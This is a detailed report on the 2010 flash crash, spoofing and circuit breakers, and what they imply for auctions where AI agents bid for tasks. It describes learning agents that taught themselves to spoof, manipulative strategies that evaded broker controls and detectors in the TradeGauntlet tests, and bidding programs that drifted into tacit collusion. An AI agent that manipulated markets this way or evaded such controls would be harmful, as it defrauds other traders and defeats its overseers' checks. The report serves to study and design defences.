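In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a third explanation, that arbitrage between markets broke down and left the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. Normally, when someone sells heavily in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. Without arbitrageurs, only local buyers can absorb the sale, so the price falls much further.

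Before the crash, prices for the same thing drifted apart. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, gives the example of the manufacturer 3M, whose share price on the BATS exchange moved well away from its price elsewhere just before it fell steeply. The E-mini, SPY and the 31 hardest-hit stocks in the S&P 500 showed similar gaps, and the stocks whose prices drifted apart first also crashed first. At the widest point, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, people were offering the E-mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY, though both track the S&P 500. In a working market, arbitrageurs would have removed such a gap almost at once.

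Menkveld and Yueshen used the seller's own trading records to estimate that the sale cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the $4.1 billion. This made the company one of the main victims of the crash that its order supposedly set off. More than half of the contracts were still unsold when the price reached its lowest point, and the algorithm went on selling them at depressed prices.

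Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Price gaps between exchanges may be an early symptom of a crash rather than its cause, because quotes on different exchanges go out of date at different moments when prices move very fast. But their explanation fits the account records well. If arbitrageurs were buying most of what the long-term investors sold, and the intermediaries could hold only 6,000 contracts, even a short interruption in arbitrage would have left the seller with almost no buyers.

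Aldrich and colleagues used the most detailed market data, which recorded every order in the E-mini book to the millisecond. They found the data consistent with the official explanation that a very large, clumsy sale in a nervous market caused the crash. They also compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, the day with the most message traffic in the CME's history. The market was under similar stress that day and prices followed a similar path for most of the hour, but there was no crash, so heavy traffic alone is a poor explanation for what happened on May 6.

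Aldrich and colleagues did find that reports of some SPY trades were reaching traders later and later, starting at about the same time as the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who saw old prices mixed with new ones would have had good reason to stop trading. But the delay may only have been a result of the rush of trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

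Large sales have preceded other crashes too. Kyle and Obizhaeva list several, including the fall of January 2008, when Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had bought. In October 1987, long before high-frequency trading existed, a few large sell orders pushed the futures market down 20% at the opening. Crashes can therefore happen without fast programs, though such programs probably made the 2010 crash quicker.

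### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it. They alleged that on May 6 his program had kept large sell orders in the E-mini book for more than two hours, slightly above the current price, and moved them whenever the price moved so that nobody could accept them. At times these orders were worth close to $200 million. The authorities argued that the apparent supply had pushed the price down and helped create the imbalance behind the crash.

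Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to give up $12.8 million in gains. In January 2020, a US judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. His plea establishes that he cheated, but not that he caused the crash. The spoofing count could not have covered his trading on the day of the crash, because the law that made spoofing a crime was enacted two months later.

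Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's theory with the full order book. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, though only at prices well away from the market, which fits the accusations against Sarao. They then measured how imbalances that far from the market affected later prices on a range of days. Where they could detect an effect, it was tiny. They conclude that Sarao's orders were probably not necessary for the crash, and that even if they were, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

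The timing also helps Sarao's case. According to the authorities, his program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He used similar methods on many other days without any crash.

An indirect effect is still possible. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some trading programs may have been tracking orders deep in the book, and that the decoys may have led them to leave. The market would then have had fewer buyers when the large sale came. Nobody outside the firms concerned knows which orders those programs tracked, and researchers can't rerun the day without Sarao. The average effect of decoys on ordinary days may also understate their effect when buyers are already scarce.

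Whether Sarao's orders caused the crash matters less to a platform's designers than to a court. If they did, a single dishonest participant with modest means could do great damage, but banning spoofing would probably not have been enough, since an honest order could have had the same effect. If they didn't, the market was fragile enough to crash without any dishonesty, and a ban would not have prevented it.

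### Comparing the crash with task auctions

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite Kirilenko and colleagues' study among their sources for the claim that errors that are tolerable in isolation could compound in networks of agents. They list feedback loops among the ways agents that adapt to each other can destabilise a system, and recommend learning from financial market regulation. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, similarly point out that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

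Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders were following their usual strategies, so "errors" doesn't quite describe their behavior. The main mistake was one company's choice of a selling rule. The crash still supports the general point. Whether something similar could happen in a task auction depends on four conditions.

During the 2010 flash crash, trading programs reacted to each other far faster than people could intervene. AI agents can also bid within seconds, but an agent that wins a task may be busy for an hour, so bids can change quickly while the supply of free agents recovers slowly. A platform that holds one auction per task and gives bidders a minute to respond is less prone to cascades than one that updates prices continuously.

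During the crash, traders were watching the same prices, so one seller's activity influenced thousands of others. A sealed auction with one round removes that signal, but agents can still react between auctions if the platform publishes winning prices. Agents that run on the same language model might respond to those prices in the same way, even without contact. Zhou and colleagues' Agora largely avoids this problem because the platform calculates the bids itself.

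**Resale or subcontracting.** The 2010 loop needed contracts that anyone could buy and resell unchanged within a second. A reserved hour of computing time can be resold this way, but a programming task usually can't. In Gemp and colleagues' chains, each agent works on the task before reselling it. Agents that passed a task in circles would earn nothing unless later agents would pay more for work that hadn't improved.

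Subcontracting can also create a loop. Suppose each task on a platform leads its contractor to announce r further tasks on average. If r is below 1, one original task produces 1/(1 − r) tasks in total, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number of tasks keeps growing until the money, the time or the agents run out. The mathematics is the same as in the selling example, with r in place of n × 0.09. A small change in how readily agents delegate could therefore have a large effect on the platform's workload.

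Waddell & Reed's algorithm kept selling however low the price went. A buyer's agent would behave similarly if its instructions were to get a hundred tasks done by five o'clock at any price, or to announce every failed task again at a higher price. An operator might also buy computing time in proportion to the number of recent requests. If subcontracting had inflated that number, the operator would buy more than its customers needed and drive up the price for everyone. Participants choose these rules that ignore price, so a platform can't exclude them through its choice of auction format, though it can require every buyer to state a maximum price.

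The table shows how far the auction format itself supplies the conditions.

| Format | Prices visible while others bid | Resale or subcontracting |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed auction per task | No | Only if the winner may subcontract |
| Sequential auctions of a half-finished task | Between steps | Yes, but each step should add work |
| Auctions by contractors who split up their tasks | Depends on the platform | Yes, and the number of tasks can grow |
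| Order book for computing time | Yes | Yes, often unchanged |

An order book for computing time most resembles the 2010 market. Most designs for assigning tasks meet only some of the conditions, so the crash is weak evidence about them. These designs are still new, and a platform that starts with separate sealed auctions could later publish live prices or allow resale because its users want them.

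A shortage of capacity is a more general danger. The E-mini's intermediaries could hold only a few thousand contracts, and each AI agent can likewise do only so many tasks at a time. In an auction where agents sell their work, however, a shortage makes the price jump. Suppose A, B and C normally ask for 30, 40 and 55, and a fourth agent, which the platform requires to bid, asks for 10,000 to avoid getting the work. If a burst of subcontracted tasks occupies the first three, the fourth wins at 10,000, which is the same failure as the Apple trade at almost $100,000.

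Reversing the damage would also be harder in a task auction. The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades in 2010 because shares and money can go back to their owners. A platform can refund the payment for a finished task, but it can't give back the computing time the agent used.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-mini at 2:45:28 is designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the CME's system halts trading when such a chain would move the price more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, in one jump. The E-mini had already lost nearly 5% without triggering it because the price had fallen in smaller steps.

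During the five-second pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no trades were made. The exchange then reopened with a single-price auction. This briefly turned a continuous market into something like the batch auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim later proposed. Buyers had time to return, and the fast traders could no longer pass contracts to each other.

The price stopped falling when trading resumed, and many people credit the halt. Aldrich and colleagues are less certain, because the system began labelling the late trade reports at almost the same time. With only one event to study, researchers can't tell whether the halt caused the recovery or only gave the data feeds time to improve.

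Stock exchanges had no common rule of this kind for single stocks. A market-wide circuit breaker existed, but the fall didn't quite reach its 10% threshold. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many stocks under its own rules, while other exchanges kept trading. Later that month, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a common limit to how far a single stock could move before trading paused.

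In 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the temporary rule that followed the crash. It bans trades outside a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks, the band is 5% in each direction during most of the day. If the average is $39.98, which was Accenture's price at 2:46, nobody can sell below about $37.98, so a one-cent trade is impossible. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it prevents a sudden jump but allows a slower decline.

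*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, 2019) uses Nasdaq order-book data to measure the effects of the new pauses. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility rose afterwards. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also widened, which made trading more expensive. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

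On August 24, 2015, the system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds as prices fell steeply at the opening. Arbitrageurs compare a fund's price with the prices of the shares it owns, which was difficult when trading in one or the other kept stopping. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right that arbitrage protects markets from crashes, halts in single stocks can weaken that protection, even though they are meant to support it.

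China had a worse experience with trading halts. A rule that took effect in January 2016 paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt can stop them, and so cause the halt. Bad economic news may partly explain the falls, but the two thresholds were so close together that the first pause gave traders an obvious reason to sell quickly.

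Halts also can't stop a justified fall in prices. The US market-wide circuit breaker, by then set to halt trading after a 7% fall, went off on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted.

A task platform could use the same tools, but it would need a reference price. All Accenture shares are alike, so a price of one cent is plainly a mistake. Two programming tasks can differ tenfold in difficulty, so a bid 60% below the last winning price may be reasonable. Price bands would therefore suit standard goods such as computing time better than individual tasks. For individual tasks, a maximum price for each would keep the placeholder bid of 10,000 from winning, and a limit on how often contractors may split a task would stop the number of tasks from growing indefinitely.

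A halt delays requests, as a batch auction does, and the delay matters most for quick ones. If several platforms use the same agents or computers, a halt on one sends its buyers to the others and may cause a shortage there, unless all the platforms halt at the same time.

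## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

Researchers can simulate the same market with and without a manipulator and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash of May 6, 2010 without Navinder Sarao's orders. In a simulation, they can also trace every order to the trader behind it, which public market data doesn't allow. But they have to decide how the other traders behave, and that decision can change the result.

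### Choosing resources on delayed information

The oldest of these simulations contain no dishonest agents. Between 1988 and 1991, Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart studied "computational ecosystems", in which many programs share computers without a central controller. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), their 1988 paper gave an equation for agents that choose resources using imperfect and outdated information. The 1989 paper showed that simulations agreed with the equation, and the 1991 paper described a way to remove instability.

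Suppose, for example, that 100 agents use two equally fast servers, and 40 of them start on server 1. At each step, a fifth of the agents on each server reconsider, and they all choose the server that looks less busy. The table gives the number of agents on server 1.

| Step | Current information | Information two steps old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 42 | 62 |
| 3 | 53 | 69 |
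| 4 | 43 | 55 |
| 5 | 54 | 44 |
| 6 | 43 | 35 |
| 7 | 55 | 28 |
| 8 | 44 | 43 |

When agents have current information, the number on server 1 stays within 10 of an even split. When their information is old, each agent still makes a sensible choice given what it knows, but agents keep joining server 1 at steps 2 and 3, when it is already busier, and keep leaving it at steps 6 and 7, when it is already quieter. The number on server 1 then continues to swing between about 28 and 71.

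Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the general model. If f is the share of agents using resource 1, then

df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice of resource, and ρ is the chance that an agent picks resource 1 when it does. That chance is 50% when the two resources seem to pay equally well and approaches 100% as resource 1's apparent advantage grows. Uncertainty about the payoffs makes the change more gradual. With a delay of τ, agents base their choice on the value of f at time t − τ.

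In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, resource 1 yields 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and resource 2 yields 4 + 3f, where f is the fraction of agents using resource 1. The two yields are equal when f is 75%, but uncertainty moves the balance point to about 70%. Near that point, the equation implies that disturbances die out if the age of the agents' information is less than about 0.6 times the average interval between an agent's decisions. If the information is older, the oscillations persist. When nearly all agents used information five times as old as that interval, the system was chaotic, fluctuating without settling into a regular cycle.

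*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) proposed rewarding performance as a remedy. Agents can follow different strategies, such as using information of different ages, and strategies that earn more gain followers. Youssefmir and Huberman's example had 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45, and 99% of agents started with the shortest delay. The fluctuations died away as the agents spread out over the other strategies. Older information can help because, in a regular cycle, the situation one full cycle ago resembles the present. Agents that use information of different ages also no longer all move at once.

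Stability may be temporary. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, sudden bursts of instability interrupted the stable periods. Many mixtures of strategies keep the system stable, so agents drift among them with little loss of reward until they happen to reach one that makes it unstable. Differences in reward then lead the agents back to a stable mixture. When agents changed strategies more often, bursts were more frequent but ended sooner.

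This remedy also requires agents that adapt in the right way, which a platform open to everyone's agents can't ensure. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, therefore changed the resources instead. Each resource randomly rejects some requests, and rejects more when it is busier. They tested this with two resources and 20 agents, and an agent rejected by one resource tried the other. The agents waited in line in one test and took places of declining quality in the other.

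| Age of information | Time per task | Time with rejections | Quality | Quality with rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 160 | 160 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 167 | 161 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

Rejecting requests removed nearly all the harm from old information, but the resources turned away about a third of requests in the first test and around 60% in the second. To avoid needless rejections, Klein and colleagues had each resource start rejecting only when it detected regular swings in its load. If both resources become busy together, total demand has probably changed, but if one becomes busy as the other empties, the cause is more likely delayed information.

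Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2025), in *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a large population of selfish agents settles on an optimal set of actions when payoffs are shared in a "proportionally fair" way, which weighs gains and losses in percentage terms.

None of these models includes an auction. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built an auction for time on real computers. Idle workstations sold slices of time, usually a minute long, in sealed second-price auctions, and programs bid with money from their users. In a test with six machines, money entered the system at 6 cents a second, so each machine should have earned 1 cent a second. The average price was 0.98 cents, with fluctuations of about 13%. When a new program doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few rounds and stayed there.

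So an auction for computing time doesn't have to oscillate. But the test was small, and the programs spent budgets rather than seeking profits. In larger networks, where programs saw only neighbouring machines, prices for identical machines drifted apart until the programs changed how they spent their money. Waldspurger and colleagues also warned that a network of programs may be less diverse than a human economy, and therefore less stable.

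### Spoofing in simulated order books

A decoy order can mislead only traders that take it into account, so a model of spoofing depends on how its traders set their prices. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes two common types of trader. "Zero-intelligence" traders choose prices largely at random and ignore other traders' orders. "Heuristic belief learning" traders use recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted.

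Suppose an agent of the second type can supply an hour of computing time at a cost of 30. It estimates a 90% chance of selling at 40 and a 40% chance of selling at 50. Its expected profit is 9 at the lower price and 8 at the higher one, so it asks for 40. A rival then places decoy buy orders. A zero-intelligence trader would not react to them, but this agent now estimates a 60% chance of selling at 50. Its expected profit at that price rises to 12, so it asks for 50, and the rival can undercut it at 45.

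Learning from the order book therefore helps an honest agent but also makes it vulnerable to manipulation. A platform could hide part of the book, which, as *TradeGauntlet* points out, limits how far displayed orders can move prices. But hiding orders also deprives honest agents of information, so whether it helps depends on how much manipulation there is.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used a simulated stock market to measure who gains and who loses from spoofing. The market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders that compared the price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders that predicted price movements from the order book. Byrd added a programmed spoofer and ran the market with and without its decoy orders, for 1,160 simulated days in total. The fast traders lost money to the spoofer, and the other two groups gained slightly. Byrd suggests that the fast traders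 had been exploiting the other two groups and no longer could.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It could buy, sell, place a waiting buy order slightly below the market price, move that order, cancel it or do nothing. The program learned to spoof, even though none of these actions is improper by itself and Byrd did nothing to encourage spoofing. A version that could not place or cancel waiting orders learned to trade at a modest profit.

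Byrd also trained a detector to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, scoring each sequence from 0 to 1. He used the score to guide new learners, either by reducing their reward for profits that followed suspicious sequences or by making suspicious actions less likely. The table shows average daily profit in simulated dollars.

| Trader under test | Its own profit | Profit of a typical fast trader | Profit of a zero-intelligence trader | Detector score |
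|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 517 | −1,654 | 55 | 0.000 |
| Learner without waiting orders | 405 | −1,776 | 59 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | −756,587 | 10,510 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 19,987 | −86,130 | 1,268 | 0.072 |
| Learner with discouraged actions | 21,871 | −83,964 | 1,263 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner kept less than 1% of what the ten fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who had no part in the scheme. A spoofer's profit can therefore greatly understate its victims' losses. But these gains and losses cancel out, so they don't show whether the market became less efficient.

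Byrd concludes that the guided learners remained profitable without spoofing, but that may be too generous, because a typical fast trader still lost about 50 times as much to them as to the honest program. They may have found a legitimate advantage or a kind of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd can't tell which, because he defines spoofing by the detector's score. He acknowledges that the guidance works only against behaviour the detector can identify, and the detector was trained on a single basic spoofing strategy.

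Manipulating agents can also learn. Byrd describes work from 2020 in which the computer scientists Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing program to make its orders look like ordinary market making, and trained a detector to tell the two apart.

The earlier paper *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a trader's progress as moves on a small grid. Some moves are blocked because nobody wants to trade, and a manipulative order can remove the obstacle. Manipulation outperformed honest trading, but the model assumes that other traders respond to the false order. It can therefore show when manipulation would be worthwhile, but not whether it would work. In Byrd's market, the response comes from how the other traders trade.

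### Testing controls on trading agents

*TradeGauntlet* describes a simulator for testing the controls that a broker might place around an AI trader. Some controls block an order before it reaches the market, and others examine trading afterwards and raise alerts. Anthropic's language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions. They either bought a set quantity or acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time. The tasks were legitimate, and nobody told the models to manipulate the market.

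Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In market making, every alert came from a model trading with itself, when its new order matched one it had left in the book. Without controls, this happened in 10 of 30 sessions with Sonnet, and a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced it to 2 of 30. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder only made it trade less. Blocking such orders eliminated the alerts, but the full set of controls reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%.

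The absence of alerts after that is weak evidence of good conduct. If a control blocks every order that could trigger an alert, none will appear, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Likewise, if a task platform bans late withdrawals, their absence doesn't show that its bidders are honest.

Search programs also found profitable ways to mislead the simulated market without triggering the rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 manipulative sessions tested, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of an honest, large market maker. When the researchers asked Sonnet to take over the search, it declined in all 240 rounds. That result covers only one model and one prompt, and a person or a simple program could still do the search.

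A manipulator's earnings depended heavily on how prices responded to displayed orders. In one version, prices moved only when the imbalance between buy and sell orders passed a threshold chosen by the researchers. The strategies the search found gained nothing from the price response when the threshold was 0.4, but gained 48 units per session when it was 0.2, even though the controls were the same.

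The researchers therefore estimated the response from one day of trading in five Nasdaq stocks and checked it in a second simulator, where prices moved only when other traders reacted. In that simulator, displaying more orders did not move the price further, and orders some distance from the best price had little effect. The simpler model had probably overestimated the profit from large decoys.

The results also depended on the price history used. Real prices were two to four times as volatile over a minute as the simulated ones. Strategies that had triggered no alerts in the simulator triggered them in at least 16 of 30 tests on real price histories when no controls were in place. *Get Real* (2019) presents measures of how closely a simulated order book resembles a real one. Equivalent measures for task auctions would need records of how agents bid for real work.

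### Bidders that learn to bid low

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), the bidders learn in an auction instead of an order book. Two programs repeatedly bid, in multiples of 0.05, for an item worth 1 to each. A random draw breaks ties. In a single auction, the only equilibrium under either the first-price or the second-price rule is for both to make the highest bid below 1, so the seller should receive about 0.95.

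The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each keeps an estimate, Q(b), of how profitable each bid b is, counting its effect on future auctions. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. In the standard method, it then updates its estimate for the bid it made:

new Q(b) = (1 − a) × old Q(b) + a × (profit + γ × highest Q)

The number a sets how fast each program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives the future. In the main version, the programs experiment less as time passes. They keep no record of a rival's past bids, so they can't deliberately punish the rival for competing.

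Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments with bidding programs, each consisting of a million auctions. Bids rose to the competitive level under the second-price rule but averaged only 0.24 of the item's value under the first-price rule. In a reverse auction equivalent to the first-price one, with two agents whose cost is 30 and a price ceiling of 130, competition would bring the price down to about 35, but these programs would settle at about 106 on average.

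Suppose both programs bid 0.20 in first-price auctions. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.25, it wins every time and earns 0.75 until the other reacts. Bidding even higher would only reduce its earnings, because a winner pays its own bid. The loser now earns nothing and tries other bids, and both can easily end up bidding low again. Under the second-price rule, a program that wins with a bid of 0.80 against 0.20 pays only 0.20, so it would gain nothing by lowering its bid. The loser has to bid high to win anything, so both end up bidding high and the winner pays a high price.

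Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to test other explanations and found that this difference mattered most. This result reverses the usual advice about deliberate collusion, which is easier to sustain under the second-price rule. The programs had no agreement to bid low, so "collusive" here describes only the low bids themselves.

The results also don't contradict the price-of-anarchy guarantees for first-price auctions, which concern the total value created. Both bidders value the item equally, so no value is lost whichever one wins, and the seller bears the whole cost.

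The first-price auction became competitive when the seller told bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then update their estimates for every bid, not only the one they had made. If a rival had bid 0.40, a program could calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for that bid fell. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved one of its auction systems to the first-price rule. A task platform could do the same, though the theory of repeated games suggests that better information about rivals also helps bidders that collude deliberately.

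Adding a third bidder raised revenue but did not eliminate the low bids. It is uncertain how far this result extends to other bidders. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the result comes from particular implementations of Q-learning, with identical programs on both sides. Real agents have different costs and may use different methods. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the first-price auction with language models as the bidders.

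### Markets for half-finished tasks

In the auctions that Gemp and colleagues study, low bids can stop the work. An agent earns its income by reselling its half-finished task, so that income depends on competition among the next buyers.

Suppose a finished translation earns a reward of $1. The last agent in the chain spends 1 cent on its step, so the half-finished translation is worth 99 cents to it. If it is the only bidder, it can offer almost nothing, and the agent before it can't recover the 2 cents it spent and leaves the market. If a second buyer arrives with a cost of 1.5 cents, the half-finished translation is worth 98.5 cents to that buyer. The last agent must now bid close to that amount to be sure of winning, so the earlier agent earns much more than it spent.

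Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators in which a task might pass through several languages. With only one agent for each language pair, the market collapsed. Agents that faced a single buyer went bankrupt, and their exit left other agents with a single buyer too. Two versions of a second-price rule did not help, and the buyer paid nothing in either. In one, the platform paid the seller the buyer's full bid, which required a subsidy of 88 cents at one step. In the other, the seller received only what the buyer paid, and so earned nothing.

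Earlier theory assumed exact copies of every agent, but perfect competition between identical rivals removes all the profit, so nobody has a reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues therefore gave rival translators costs up to 50% above or below a common figure. Under the first-price rule, two competitors per step were enough for two of the four bidding methods, and four were enough for all of them. One of the methods that failed with two competitors bid randomly around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it lost about half the auctions it could have won.

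The bidding method mattered even more when the agents were language models. In one test, agents bought documents from competing publishers' collections and combined them into an answer. The table compares the market with a single model that controlled the whole search.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Single controller, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
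| Market of small models, Mirror Descent bidding | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market of small models, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 |

The two markets used the same language models and auction rule. Mirror Descent lowers an agent's bid a little after each win and raises it after each loss. PPO, a general-purpose learning method, compares each profit with the agent's past average. As competition increased and profits shrank, even winning bids earned less than that average, so the agents learned to bid too low. On another set of questions, which required combining facts from several paragraphs, the market using Mirror Descent succeeded 85% of the time and the one using PPO 58%. Good results in a market of this kind therefore depend partly on its bidding software.

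The market also had help from a central assessor, a separate language model that read the work so far and rated how useful each agent would be next. In the publisher test, the designers instructed it to rate the agent that writes the final answer at 0 or 1 out of 10 until the necessary facts were in place. Some of the coordination therefore came from these instructions rather than from prices. The assessor accounted for almost half the cost in that test and about 94% in the test on combining facts.

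Gemp and colleagues list this dependence on a central assessor among their limitations. Their agents also work one after another and consider only the current transaction. The researchers leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work, but the collapse with one buyer suggests that collusion could have a similar effect. If the only two bidders for a step had the same owner, or agreed not to compete, the agents before them would again face a single buyer.

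## Experiments in which language models bid for work

To bid sensibly, a language model has to predict whether it will succeed at a task and how much the attempt will cost. Researchers have recently begun to test how well models do this, and some have also let models set prices, hire each other and pay for the results. A bad bid in these experiments can be an error, in which the model misjudges its own ability or cost. It can also be strategic, with the model misstating something or holding out for a better price because doing so may be profitable. Better forecasts would reduce the errors, but reducing strategic bidding requires better rules.

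### How well models predict their own success

In *MarketBench*, published in April 2026, Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan tested six language models on 93 software tasks. Each task was a real problem from a public programming project, with tests that show whether a fix works. Before attempting a task, each model read the description and estimated both its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use (tokens are the short pieces of text that providers charge for).

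The models' average stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%, but their actual success rates ranged only from 75% to 81%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview overestimated its success rate by 12 percentage points, while GPT-5.2, which solved the same number of tasks, underestimated its own by 17. The two Claude models' estimates were within about 4 points of their actual rates. Some of the underestimates may come from the wording of the question, which mentioned only a single attempt, whereas the models could run tests and revise their work in the runs that determined the success rates.

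All six models underestimated their token use. GPT-5.2-pro used 1.5 times as many tokens as it had predicted, and Gemini used 31 times as many.

These errors appear to have been unintentional. The question didn't mention an auction or a payment, so the models had no incentive to exaggerate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that could perfectly predict its own success would earn 50 cents per contract.

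Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after seeing itself fail, but the decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Most of the improvement came from accepting less work, with little from choosing the right contracts. The overestimates cost the models money and misled nobody else, so they too look like errors.

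The models in both studies are now fairly old, but the problem hasn't gone away. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. All of them overestimated how often they would succeed. GLM-5.2 did so by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

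The GPT models in *MarketBench* were too cautious, whereas those that Barkan and colleagues tested were too confident. Because the direction of the error varies, a platform can't correct every model's forecast by subtracting the same amount.

A high estimate of success doesn't by itself show whether a bidder is mistaken or bluffing. One possible test is to ask the same model for its chance of success twice, once when a high answer helps it win work and once when it doesn't. An honest error should be about the same both times. Even if the error is honest, the model's owner has no reason to correct overconfidence that brings in profitable work.

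### From a wrong forecast to a bad bid

Fradkin and Krishnan didn't ask the models for prices. A program calculated each bid from the model's forecasts. Suppose an agent receives its bid b if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and bears the cost of the attempt either way. If p is its chance of success, its average profit is p × b − (1 − p) × penalty − cost. The bid at which this is zero is the break-even bid:

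b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

If the cost is $0.10, the penalty is $2 and the true chance of success is 80%, the break-even bid is (0.10 + 0.40) / 0.80, or $0.625. If the agent believes its chance is 93%, it calculates a break-even bid of (0.10 + 0.14) / 0.93, or about $0.26. This modest error cuts the bid by more than half, mainly because the agent expects to pay the penalty much less often.

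The lower bid wins more often, but the agent still fails one time in five. If it receives only the $0.26 it asked for, its average profit per task is 0.80 × 0.26 − 0.40 − 0.10, or about −$0.29. A second-price rule protects it only if its rivals are better informed. It breaks even if an equally able rival bids $0.625, because it receives that amount, but it still loses about $0.29 if the rival makes the same mistake and bids $0.26.

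Each simulated auction had only one bidder, and the program drew a price limit at random between $0 and $1. If the model bid below the limit, it won and received the limit. The bid couldn't influence the limit, so the model's best policy was to bid its break-even amount, as in a second-price auction.

With these limits, the agent that correctly bids $0.625 would win 37.5% of auctions and earn an average of about 5.6 cents per auction. The agent that bids $0.26 would win 74% and earn about 0.2 cents. It would make money when the limit is high but lose nearly all of it on tasks it should not have won.

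The table shows what happened when the program used the models' own forecasts, with a penalty of $2. The last column shows what a model would have earned if it had known which tasks it could solve.

| Model | Stated chance | Success rate | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
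| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

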